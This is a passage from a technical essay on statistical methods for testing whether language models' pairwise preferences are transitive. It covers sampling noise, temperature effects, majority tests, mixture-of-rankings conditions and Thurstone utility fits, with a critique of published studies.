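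The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every pair is equally close. If a model prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, it will probably prefer A to C more strongly. If that third probability is 0.99, the cycle rate falls from 9 percent to 1.8 percent. Most cycles caused by noise involve options of nearly equal value, where a wrong order also matters least.

Researchers who study people have mistaken noise for inconsistency before. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* (2010), Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between lotteries, with 20 repetitions of each of ten pairs, and classified 18 people as intransitive using a homemade index of intransitivity. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) reanalyzed the experiment with statistical tests built on explicit models of random choice. They found strong evidence for a transitive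 model in 14 people and for a model that allows intransitive preferences in only seven. The results for the other nine were inconclusive. One person scored 0.42 on the index, well above the cutoff of 0.3, although the tests strongly favored transitive preferences. Another scored exactly 0.30, and the tests gave very strong evidence against transitivity.

These tests need repeated answers, because with one answer per pair an experimenter can only compare the number of cycles with what some assumed level of noise would produce. Noise may not account for all of a model's cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested whether noise alone could explain them, and rejected that explanation for nearly all the models and sets of options it examined.

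### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 is a popular convention because it removes most of the noise without requiring more samples. If a model would pick tea over coffee with probability 0.6 in a one-letter answer, at temperature 0 it picks tea every time. For a model with one fixed ranking, every cycle in the table above disappears as long as the probability of picking the higher-ranked option was above 0.5.

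But this removes information about the strength of the preference along with the noise, as with the neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues collected. A model that assigns tea a probability of 0.51 and a model that assigns it 0.99 produce identical records, however often the experimenter repeats the question.

The temperature setting can also distort averages over many questions. *GYROval* cites a warning by Miller, whose example uses one-token true-or-false answers. Moving from temperature 1 to temperature 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4, and shifted an expected score from 2/3 to 3/4. If a model's probabilities of answering "true" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance across questions is 1/12. At temperature 0 each probability becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. Temperature 0 exaggerates preferences in the same way. A model that leans slightly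 toward the cheaper product in every comparison will choose it 100 percent of the time.

A model that reasons before it answers may not give its most common answer at temperature 0. Suppose a model's reasoning about two portfolios starts with "risk" 40 percent of the time and then always leads to the safe portfolio. It starts with "growth" 35 percent of the time and with "return" 25 percent of the time, and both always lead to the risky portfolio. Over many samples, the model chooses the risky portfolio about 60 percent of the time. At temperature 0, the software picks the most likely first word, "risk", so the model chooses the safe portfolio every time.

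Setting the temperature to 0 also doesn't remove the variation that batching causes in served models. *GYROval* reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained 80 different completions from 1,000 runs on a large open-weight model. With routines whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical, but these routines reduced the server's throughput by roughly a third, and hosted services don't currently guarantee that they use them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change the responses, so an experimenter who runs the model privately may still see variation.

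*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and got distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. These figures overstate the problem for preference experiments, because two differently worded answers can express the same choice. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, argues from earlier research that the variation left at temperature 0 affects only the few items on which two options are almost equally likely. This must be roughly right when the model answers with one letter, since a small shift in the probabilities can change the top letter only if the top two were almost equal. But long reasoning gives rounding errors many more opportunities to change the outcome.

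An experimenter may be able to find the exposed questions without repeating any questions. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that the shifts were similar in size for all the models it tested, and suggests estimating their effect from the token probabilities of a single run. This works only when the provider reveals those probabilities.

Some models ignore the temperature setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, requested temperature 0 on every call, but DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model states that the parameter has no effect and triggers no error. A check confirmed this when the same prompt, sent twice, produced the same correct answer through two different derivations. A methods section that reports "temperature 0" may therefore describe what the experimenter requested rather than how the model sampled.

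### The most common of many answers

Using the most common answer avoids these problems because the experimenter repeats the question without changing the temperature. It also works when the single line of reasoning produced at temperature 0 would be unrepresentative. But close preferences take many samples to detect, and experimenters often take few. Scherrer and colleagues, for example, drew five or ten per question form.

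If a model picks tea over coffee with probability 0.6, tea will be the most common answer in ten samples only 63 percent of the time. The samples will split evenly 20 percent of the time, and coffee will be the most common answer the other 17 percent.

| True probability of choosing tea | Tea majority in 10 samples | Tie in 10 samples | Coffee majority in 10 samples | Tea majority in 100 samples |
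|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 40% | 25% | 35% | 54% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 10% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Ten samples are enough to detect a strong preference but help little with a very weak one. If a model picks one of two options with probability 0.51, an experimenter would need about 6,800 samples to have a 95 percent chance of finding that option in the majority. Sampling all 45 pairs of ten options that many times would take about 300,000 prompts for a single question form.

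The errors also affect consistency scores. If a model has one fixed ranking but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair with probability 0.6, its single answers form cycles in 24 percent of triples. Using the most common of ten answers, with ties settled by a coin toss, lowers the rate only to 20 percent. Lowering it to 2 percent takes about 100 samples per pair. A study that reports modal answers from ten samples may therefore have removed much less noise than its readers suppose.

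Ties also need a rule, and the possible rules are much the same as for refusals: force a winner (here with a coin toss), drop the pair, or count it as indifference. An odd number of samples prevents ties between two options, but it produces a majority even if the model is equally likely to pick either one.

Recording only the most common answer discards the size of the majority, even with unlimited samples. A 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority each count as one choice. Temperature 0 has the same weakness, but an experimenter who takes many samples has the frequencies and can report them.

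### Majorities that form a cycle

The standard consistency test for modal answers is weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that the majority choices contain no cycle. With $P_{AB}$ for the probability of choosing A over B, it requires for all options A, B and C that

$$\text{if } P_{AB} \ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P_{BC} \ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P_{AC} \ge \tfrac12.$$

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) explain in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that the condition holds exactly when we can give each option a utility such that A's utility is at least as high as B's whenever the model picks A over B at least half the time. Brown and colleagues describe the chooser behind the condition as someone with a single fixed ranking who errs less than half the time on any pair. An experimenter who tests a model's most common answers this way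 treats the model as one such chooser and all variation in its answers as error.

Majorities are less likely to fit a ranking by chance when there are more options. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of majorities fit a ranking. With five options, 120 of 1,024 patterns do, or 12 percent. With seven, the share is 0.24 percent.

Song and colleagues tested weak stochastic transitivity on ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with gambles from earlier experiments on people, such as a 7/24 chance of winning 5.00 against an 8/24 chance of winning 4.75. They used five sets of five gambles and wrote the amounts and chances in six ways. They presented each pair in both orders with ten random seeds, so each majority was based on 20 answers, with 60,000 answers in total. They then computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, for weak stochastic transitivity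 against a model that allows any choice probabilities.

In 300 such tests, Song and colleagues found substantial evidence against weak stochastic transitivity only once, for Llama 3 8B Instruct when the prompt gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. This is a good result for the models, but they didn't necessarily pass the other 299 tests, because Bayes factors between 0.316 and 3.16 counted as inconclusive and 20 answers per pair leave close preferences uncertain. Each model had to answer with a single token, so the result applies to choices without reasoning.

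A failure would not have to mean that the model's preferences are incoherent. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that a group of voters with consistent rankings can have cyclic majorities, and the same can happen within one model. Suppose a model thinks about drinks in terms of taste, price or caffeine, each with probability one third, and that each consideration leads to a consistent ranking:

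- taste: tea, coffee, juice
- price: coffee, juice, tea
- caffeine: juice, tea, coffee

The caffeine ranking puts drinks with less caffeine first. Tea ranks above coffee on taste and caffeine, so the model picks tea over coffee two thirds of the time. It also picks coffee over juice two thirds of the time, because of taste and price, and juice over tea two thirds of the time, because of price and caffeine. The most common answers therefore form a cycle, even though the model follows a consistent ranking each time it answers.

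More samples make this model look worse. The next table compares it with a model that has one fixed ranking and picks the higher-ranked option two thirds of the time. Both models have majorities of the same size, and a coin toss again settles ties.

| Samples per pair | Cycle rate with one ranking and random errors | Cycle rate with three equally likely rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 33% |
| 10 | 12% | 63% |
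| 100 | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

The two models are hard to tell apart from single answers. A hundred samples per pair of drinks separate them almost perfectly, but an experimenter who looks only at the most common answer for each pair will conclude that the second model is irrational. If we instead asked the second model to rank all three drinks in one answer, and it kept to one consideration throughout, we would never see a cycle. Testing whether a model's choices fit some mixture of consistent rankings is a separate task that requires the choice frequencies.

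### How large a majority counts as a preference

Weak stochastic transitivity uses a threshold of one half, which is natural for predicting the more likely answer but low for attributing a preference. If a model picks one charity over another 52 percent of the time, an agent built on it would donate to the other in almost half of its runs, and few people would say that agent prefers the first.

A stricter test still assumes one ranking but requires the model to follow it in every pair with some higher probability. The result can depend on the threshold. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 60 sets of moral choices fit a single ranking at a threshold of 50 percent, but only 8 did at 90 percent. Most of the sets that fit only at the lower threshold have a consistent order of majorities but fail the stricter test because at least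 one majority is too small.

The 90 percent test therefore measures both consistency and decisiveness. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee 95 percent of the time, tea over juice 95 percent of the time, and coffee over juice 55 percent of the time. These preferences are coherent, since the model likes tea best and is nearly indifferent between the other two. It would pass the test with a 50 percent threshold but fail with a 90 percent threshold, because its preference for coffee over juice is too weak.

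An experimenter could avoid this by treating every pair below the threshold as a tie and looking for cycles among the rest. Fishburn's rule does this for pairs by counting an option as chosen if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the highest one. A 90 percent threshold corresponds to a fraction of one ninth. The model above then has a clear favorite and one tie, so it passes. The three equally likely rankings also pass, because each majority is only two thirds and so counts as a tie. But a model that answers at random passes too, so the experimenter has to report the number of ties along with the number of cycles.

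If a model switches between consistent rankings of three options, its majority choices can form a cycle, but the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so the probabilities of those preferences sum to at most 2. A three-option cycle in which every true majority is, say, 80 percent therefore can't come from switching between consistent rankings, and it is much stronger evidence of inconsistency than a cycle of 55 percent majorities. The limit rises to three quarters for a cycle of four options and nine tenths for a cycle of ten.

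These thresholds apply to true probabilities, which a small number of samples estimates only roughly. A model that answers at random will give the same answer at least eight times out of ten in 11 percent of pairs, so eight out of ten is not strong evidence of a preference in an experiment with 45 pairs. A cutoff of nine out of ten is also an unreliable test of the 90 percent threshold. A model whose true probability is 0.9 will fall below the cutoff 26 percent of the time, and one whose true probability is 0.8 will reach it 38 percent of the time.

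## Testing choice frequencies against a mixture of rankings

If a model picks tea over coffee in 70 of 100 samples, it may be following a different ranking in the other 30, with coffee above tea. Majority tests count those 30 answers as errors. An experimenter who wants to allow for different rankings can instead check whether some mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the observed choice frequencies.

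### Rankings that vary from one answer to the next

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak studied this hypothesis around 1960. Before each choice, the chooser draws a ranking at random from a fixed distribution, then picks whichever option that ranking places higher. With $\theta(R)$ for the probability of drawing ranking $R$, the probability of choosing X over Y is the total probability of the rankings that place X above Y:

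$$P_{XY} = \sum_{R\,:\,X \text{ above } Y} \theta(R).$$

The distribution over rankings can have any shape, from all its weight on one ranking to some weight on every possible ranking. Economists call this the general random utility model, because drawing a random utility for each option, with no ties, amounts to drawing a random ranking.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places at a time. The adviser teaches in a different building each day and always picks the closer place. Her majority choices form a cycle, like those of the model that switched between taste, price and caffeine. Another student's adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop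 70 percent of the time. These majority choices fit a ranking, but no schedule of teaching locations could produce the frequencies.

To see why, suppose the second adviser also picks the closer place. The alumni center is farther than the library 10 percent of the time, and the library is farther than the coffee shop 10 percent of the time. At least 80 percent of the time, then, neither is true, and the alumni center must be the closest of the three. She should pick it over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time. In general,

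$$P_{XZ} \ge 1 - (1-P_{XY}) - (1-P_{YZ}), \quad\text{or}\quad P_{XY}+P_{YZ}-P_{XZ}\le 1.$$

The same argument with the options in reverse order shows that the sum can't be negative either. For three options, a mixture of rankings therefore requires $P_{XY}+P_{YZ}-P_{XZ}$ to lie between 0 and 1.

Any three probabilities that meet this requirement come from some mixture of rankings. The three probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and each of the eight corners represents a chooser who always answers each pair the same way. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles. Mixing the rankings gives every point between the six ranking corners. The two limits on the sum remove the regions around the cycles and leave exactly these points, which fill two thirds of the cube. The majority condition keeps three quarters of the cube, but neither region contains the other, so a model can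 pass either test and fail the other.

| Tea over coffee | Coffee over juice | Tea over juice | First two minus third | Majorities | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Fit a ranking | Possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.25 | Fit a ranking | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Cycle | Possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | Cycle | Impossible |

A model with a single ranking could produce the second row if tea and juice were hard for it to compare. It would then make mistakes 45 percent of the time on that pair and 10 percent of the time on the others. The majority test allows such mistakes, but a mixture does not, since every choice in it follows some ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer the stricter hypothesis partly because they find it unsatisfying for a theory to allow error rates near 50 percent. They reanalyzed data from more than 20 studies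 of people and animals, some designed to provoke intransitive choices, and found violations of the mixture condition only about as often as expected by chance.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the chooser follows rankings. The frequencies in the first row could come from a mixture of rankings or from a single ranking with a 10 percent chance of error on every pair. A model that answers by coin toss has a sum of 0.5 and passes easily, because a mixture that gives every ranking equal weight produces the same frequencies. Yet if it were asked about each pair once, its answers would form a cycle one time in four. A pass means more when the probabilities are far from one half.

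As with the pooled snack choices, the frequencies can't show whether the rankings belong to one chooser or many. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion paper by the same three researchers, sets out the statistical assumptions for both cases. The answers must be independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change during the experiment. To meet these assumptions, experimenters who study one person insert unrelated questions between trials, while those who study language models can use new conversations.

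### Larger sets of options

Mathematicians have proved that with four or five options, a mixture exists if every set of three satisfies the condition. With six or more, every set of three can satisfy it even though no mixture exists, because a contradiction can then involve more than three options.

Suppose three brands each sell a tea and a coffee. A model always picks a tea over another brand's coffee, and it picks each drink half the time in every other pair, including a brand's own tea and coffee. Every set of three drinks satisfies the condition. But a ranking that fits the certain choices can place at most one coffee above its own brand's tea. If the first and second brands' coffees were both above their teas, the order would run from the second tea to the first coffee, the first tea, the second coffee and back to the second tea. Under any mixture of these rankings, the three probabilities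 of picking a coffee over its own brand's tea can therefore sum to at most 1, but in the model's answers they sum to 1.5.

Mathematicians know all the additional conditions for six and seven options. For eight, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reports that a complete list would have at least 488,602,996 inequalities. Allowing ties in the rankings makes the problem harder, with 75,834 inequalities for only five options.

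A computer can instead search for the mixture itself. Seven options have 5,040 possible rankings, and a linear program can find weights for them that reproduce the observed probabilities, or show that none exist. Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion rankings, too many to list. Davis-Stober and colleagues avoid the list by treating each ranking as a route through a network. Each point in the network is a set of options already placed, and each step places one more. Routes that have placed the same options, in any order, share a point, so 18 options need only about 2.4 million links. A mixture corresponds to a flow along these routes.

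The test can also use menus of three or more options. The chooser draws a ranking and takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. A ranking that puts coffee first among three drinks also puts it above each of the other two. Adding a drink to a menu can therefore never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there.

### Gambles and the effect of temperature

Song and colleagues also tested the mixture hypothesis in their experiment giving gambles to ten Llama models. In 300 tests with Bayes factors, they found substantial evidence against it ten times, compared with once for the majority condition. All the failures came from chat or instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the eleven failures across both conditions.

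In most cases the mixture hypothesis also had the highest Bayes factor of those compared, partly because a narrower hypothesis gets a higher Bayes factor when the data fit it. With five options, only about 5 percent of possible sets of probabilities fit a mixture, while 12 percent satisfy the majority condition. The mixture hypothesis can therefore beat the unrestricted alternative by a factor of up to 20, while the majority condition can beat that alternative by a factor of only about 8. If a model had no preference among the gambles and chose by coin toss, its probabilities would be well inside the region that fits a mixture but on the border of the region that satisfies the majority condition, so its choices would count as strong support for a mixture.

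Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, extended the experiment to 20 open-weight models and read the choice probabilities from the first token instead of sampling. Because these probabilities were exact, they didn't need Bayes factors. They combined the five sets of gambles with six ways of writing them, averaged the probabilities over the two presentation orders, and checked all ten sets of three gambles in each of the 30 combinations. A combination failed if it had even one violation, however small.

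The models' choices fit a mixture of rankings in an average of 25.2 of the 30 combinations at temperature 0.2 and 28.1 at temperature 2. Across temperatures, base models averaged 28.5 and instruct models 24.9, but instruct models did better on the majority test, with 24.4 against 19.9 for base models. Gemma 3 27B fit a mixture in only five or six combinations at any temperature.

Song and colleagues attribute the rise with temperature to probabilities moving toward one half, not to more coherent preferences. The next table shows the effect for a model that chooses with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 at temperature 1. The logits are the same in every row.

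| Temperature | Tea over coffee | Coffee over juice | Tea over juice | First two minus third | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Possible |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 1.35 | Impossible |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.25 | Impossible |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.97 | Possible |

The majorities are identical in all four rows, but three changes to the sampling temperature are enough to turn a pass on the mixture test into a failure and back. A mixture result therefore needs to be reported with its temperature.

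Some violations look systematic. At temperature 1, Song and colleagues found majority cycles in 330 of 6,000 sets of three gambles. In 222 of those cycles, the model preferred the gamble with the larger prize when the chances of winning were close, and the gamble with the better chance when they were further apart, a pattern that Amos Tversky described in people in 1969. Qwen 3 30B produced 54 of the 222.

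They also tested answers that were not independent, by giving each of twelve models a record of its ten most recent choices before each question. The average number of combinations that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. For some models, the result depended heavily on the order of the questions. For Llama 2 13B, the number of combinations that fit ranged from 0 to all 30 depending on the order.

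Song and colleagues conclude that the models violate transitivity far more often than people do on the same gambles. The comparison is somewhat biased against the models, because the check on their exact probabilities counts every violation, while statistical tests on people disregard violations small enough to be sampling error.

### Moral choices and the effect of averaging

Wasson and colleagues used exact probabilities in the same way for the moral choices they tested against majority thresholds. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two wrongs was worse, for example a boy setting traps for stray cats or a woman spraying graffiti on a courthouse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave twelve sets of 21 pairs for each model. The researchers then ran the linear program over all 5,040 rankings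 of the principles.

Thirteen of the 60 sets fit a mixture of rankings, compared with 36 whose majority choices fit a single ranking. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 passed on five sets each and Grok 4.1 Fast on three. Gemini and Llama 4 Maverick never passed. All 13 sets also passed the majority test, so no set had cyclic majorities that a mixture could explain, as in the example of the student's adviser.

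A model can choose decisively and still fail the test. In one of its sets, Llama 4 followed a single ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair, yet the set did not fit a mixture of rankings. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.91, for example, give 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.91 = 1.07, which is just over the limit of 1. Wasson and colleagues report only passes and failures, so a sum of 1.07 counts the same as a sum of 1.7.

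Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets and repeated the tests. Four of the five models now passed the majority test and the mixture test, including Gemini, which had not passed the mixture test on any individual set. The four also had similar rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. Wasson and colleagues call this an artifact of averaging. They add that the averaged rankings match none of the rankings from individual sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but in their results GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking at one level of severity.

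Averaging can turn failures into a pass, but it can't make a model fail if every set of probabilities being averaged passes, because an average of mixtures is also a mixture. Suppose a model's probabilities for the three pairs of drinks are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 under one wording and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.45 under another. The sums are 1.25 and −0.25, so both wordings fail, but the averages are all 0.5, which passes. Averaging can also hide a position bias. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders gives exactly 0.5 for every pair, and the model appears to mix all the rankings equally.

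### Menus of 18 watches

In *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026) ran a much larger test. They built faster algorithms for the mixture problem and tried them on choices among 18 Apple Watches by GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each model in the prompt that it was buying a watch for itself and had to pick exactly one. The 8,807 menus included every pair, every set of three, and 3 percent of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in random order, for about 17.6 million answers per model.

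Chang and colleagues measured how far the observed frequencies were from the nearest mixture. They squared the difference for each watch on each menu, added the squares and took the square root. To allow for sampling error, they resampled the answers 10,000 times. Both models failed the test, with p-values that round to zero.

| Model | Distance from the nearest mixture | 95 percent confidence interval |
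|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.4 | 11.9 to 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.2 | 5.5 to 9.0 |

With so many answers, even a trivial violation would be statistically significant, so the distances are more informative than the p-values. GPT-6 Luna's distance is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of its choices from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek's to moving about 5. Neither violation is trivial, and randomizing the order of the watches should have made both smaller, because it averages the frequencies over many orders.

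A distance is also a better measure than a count of cycles. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, reversing a single pair in a ranking of 102 options creates either one cycle or 100, depending on which pair is reversed.

Chang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek deviates less from stochastic rationality than GPT-6 Luna, and the difference is significant at the 10 percent level. But more random choices can also reduce the measured distance. A model that always bought the first watch on the list would choose every watch equally often once the order was random, and its distance would be zero. The confidence intervals suggest that this kind of variation may contribute to DeepSeek's smaller distance. An interval is wider when answers to the same menu vary more, and DeepSeek's is wider even though both models gave the same number of answers. By a rough calculation from the widths, two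 answers to the same menu differed about half the time for GPT-6 Luna and about 70 percent of the time for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may therefore be closer to a mixture of rankings because its preferences are weaker, or because its choices depend more on list position.

### Single answers and frequencies from the same model

PrefGraph is a software package for revealed-preference tests. Its *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* compares a model's single answers with its answer frequencies on the same questions. The developers gave GPT-4o-mini 50 invented workplace cases, ten in each of five areas, and had it choose from menus of possible actions. There were five actions, and the menus were all ten pairs and five sets of three. They ran each case with five system prompts, which gave 250 combinations of case and prompt, each with 15 menus. The model chose from each menu once at temperature 0 for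 a SARP test, and 20 times at temperature 0.7 for a mixture test.

| Area | Pass SARP, one answer at temperature 0 | Fit a mixture, 20 answers at temperature 0.7 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | 88% | 54% | 34 |
| System alerts | 92% | 74% | 18 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| Job applications | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Procurement | 84% | 61% | 23 |

The mixture column averages the pass rates that PrefGraph lists for the five prompts. PrefGraph describes the drop as 20 to 30 points across most areas and concludes that sampling reveals inconsistencies that don't show up in a single answer.

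If a model always gives the same answer to each question, SARP and the mixture test are equivalent, because every ranking in a mixture must agree with all of those answers, so a mixture fits only if a single ranking does. The choice of test therefore doesn't explain the gap by itself. The extra failures must come from a change in the answers. At temperature 0.7, the model either gave mixed answers on some menus or consistently gave a different answer than at temperature 0.

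Only 8 to 12 percent of menus got mixed answers, or one or two of the 15 menus in an average combination. PrefGraph takes this as evidence that the inconsistency is structural rather than noise. That interpretation is reasonable for many of the failures at temperature 0. In one case, the model screened a job applicant with five years of Python experience. It chose a phone screen over putting the application on hold, but chose the hold when rejection was also on the menu. If the model gives these answers every time, neither a single ranking nor a mixture of rankings can explain them, no matter how many samples are taken.

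The additional failures at temperature 0.7 probably depend on the few menus with mixed answers, so the argument doesn't extend to them. When most answers are unanimous, the mixture condition allows almost no variation. If a model picks tea over coffee and coffee over juice 20 times out of 20, it must also pick tea over juice all 20 times. If it picks tea over juice only 19 times, the sum is 1.05 and the model fails. One stray answer among the 300 in a combination can therefore cause a failure.

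Such a failure may be real, as it is for the model in the temperature table, which passes at temperature 0 and fails at 0.7 even with unlimited samples. But sampling error alone can also cause a failure. Suppose a model ranks tea, coffee, juice 90 percent of the time and juice, tea, coffee the other 10 percent. It always picks tea over coffee, and it picks both coffee over juice and tea over juice with probability 0.9, so the true sum is exactly 1. With 20 samples per pair, there is a 39 percent chance that coffee will beat juice more often than tea does, which makes the model fail. With 1,000 samples per pair, the chance is 49 percent. More samples don't help a model on the boundary unless the test also allows for sampling error, and PrefGraph doesn't describe a way to do that. Experiments on people usually allow for it. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but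 transitive preferences*, which collected 15 choices per pair, ran a statistical test whenever the raw percentages violated the condition.

Incomplete data complicate the comparison further. PrefGraph has only partial 20-sample results for procurement, and it reports elsewhere that 150 of the 250 combinations had enough data for analysis. Missing menus make a test easier to pass, so they can't explain lower pass rates on their own. But if the two columns cover different cases, part of the gap comes from that difference. The counts are also small. In job applications, the number of combinations that pass drops from 37 of 50 to 31, and two of the five prompts show no drop.

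The gap is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o-mini is less consistent than its single answers suggest. PrefGraph publishes all the responses, so anyone could check how much of the gap is sampling error without querying the model again. For each combination that failed, they would find the nearest mixture of rankings, simulate 20 answers per menu from it many times, and count how often the simulated data fail by at least as much as the real data did.

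## Fitting one utility scale with noise

A mixture of rankings can contain thousands of different orders, so it gives no simple list of what a model prefers. Most researchers who measure language models' preferences make the stronger assumption that each option has a single average utility. They sample answers for many pairs of options, turn them into choice frequencies, fit a utility to each option, and treat any deviation from the fit as noise.

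### The Thurstone model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published the usual version of this idea in 1927. Each time the chooser considers an option, the option's utility is a random draw from a normal distribution, and the chooser takes the option with the higher draw. With $\mu$ for an option's average utility, $\sigma^2$ for its variance, and independent draws, the probability of choosing X over Y is

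$$P_{XY} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_X - \mu_Y}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If tea has an average utility of 1.2 and a variance of 0.36, and coffee has an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.64, the averages differ by 0.8 and the variances sum to 1. The model then picks tea with probability $\Phi(0.8)$, or 0.79. Making both variances four times as large lowers this to 0.66, although the averages are the same.

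The Bradley-Terry model is similar, but it gives every option the same amount of noise and replaces $\Phi$ with $1/(1+e^{-(u_X-u_Y)})$. This is the softmax formula for two tokens at temperature 1, with utilities in place of logits. The Elo ratings that Mahajan and colleagues used come from the same family of models.

Both models are special cases of a mixture of rankings, but they have far fewer parameters than a general mixture. A Thurstone model of 500 options has 1,000 parameters, an average and a variance for each option, and it predicts choices even for pairs the experiment didn't test.

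### Five hundred outcomes and 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues established this practice for language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation." They asked 18 open-weight and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" or "B". They usually sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and presented each pair in both orders, which gives 20 answers per pair.

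The conference version of *Utility Engineering* used only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of its 500 outcomes, about 7 percent. The researchers began with random pairs in which each outcome appeared twice, and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. They then asked about up to 500 new pairs whose fitted averages were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted the model again. After about 17 rounds, most of the questions had been about pairs with close averages, where an answer gives the most information about the order.

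Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs that they had left out of it. A prediction counted as correct if the option with the higher fitted utility was also the majority choice. For GPT-4o, 92.0 percent of predictions were correct, compared with 50.3 percent for a simulated model that answered by coin toss. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent value systems that emerge as models grow.

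The held-out test is good evidence against overfitting, because a scale that only reproduced the first 8,965 pairs would not predict new ones. But 92 percent is easier to reach than it may sound, because most randomly chosen pairs are far apart on the scale, like the kayak and the asteroid. The test also records only which option was chosen more often, which discards the strength of the preference.

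### Which cycles the study counted

Mazeika and colleagues also picked random sets of three outcomes and measured how often the preferences among them formed a cycle. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent. The result depends on whether they counted cycles in single samples, in majorities or in the fitted probabilities, which is unclear from the paper. In the text, they refer to sets of three from the "preference graph", which they built by combining answers, but the chart's caption refers to cycles in "sampled preferences". The appendix they cite for details gives no counting rule.

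The researchers can't have computed the cycle rate from the fitted Thurstone model. In that model, the option with the higher average utility is always the more likely choice, so the fitted majorities never form a cycle and the rate would be exactly zero for every language model. The wording suggests that they used the actual answers, but they could have used either single answers or the majority of 20 answers for each pair. If a language model picks the better option in each pair with probability 0.9, single answers would form cycles in 9 percent of sets of three options, while majorities of 20 would almost never do so.

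The conference version gives the logarithm of the cycle probability as −1.61 for GPT-4o and −0.484 for the coin-tossing model. If these are base-10 logarithms, the rates are 2.5 percent and 33 percent. Single coin tosses would form cycles only 25 percent of the time. Majorities of 20 tosses could reach 33 percent if some ties counted toward cycles, since counting every tie as a preference in both directions would give 40 percent. So the study probably counted majorities. If so, the low rates partly reflect the averaging of 20 answers.

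*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) adopted the method and has the same ambiguity. Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. Only 0.22 percent of the sampled sets of three formed a cycle, and the fitted scale matched 92.79 percent of the observed preferences. The scale can miss some preferences even when cycles are rare, because putting two neighboring scenarios in the wrong order lowers its accuracy without creating a cycle in the answers.

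A cycle rate is easier to interpret next to the rate that noise alone would produce. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies choices between films, compares the observed rate with two simulations, one that chooses by coin toss and one that draws answers from each model's fitted Bradley-Terry scale. Fewer cycles than in the coin-toss simulation shows only that the model has some preferences. If the observed rate matches the second simulation, one noisy scale could account for the number of cycles.

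### Stable averages and unstable answers

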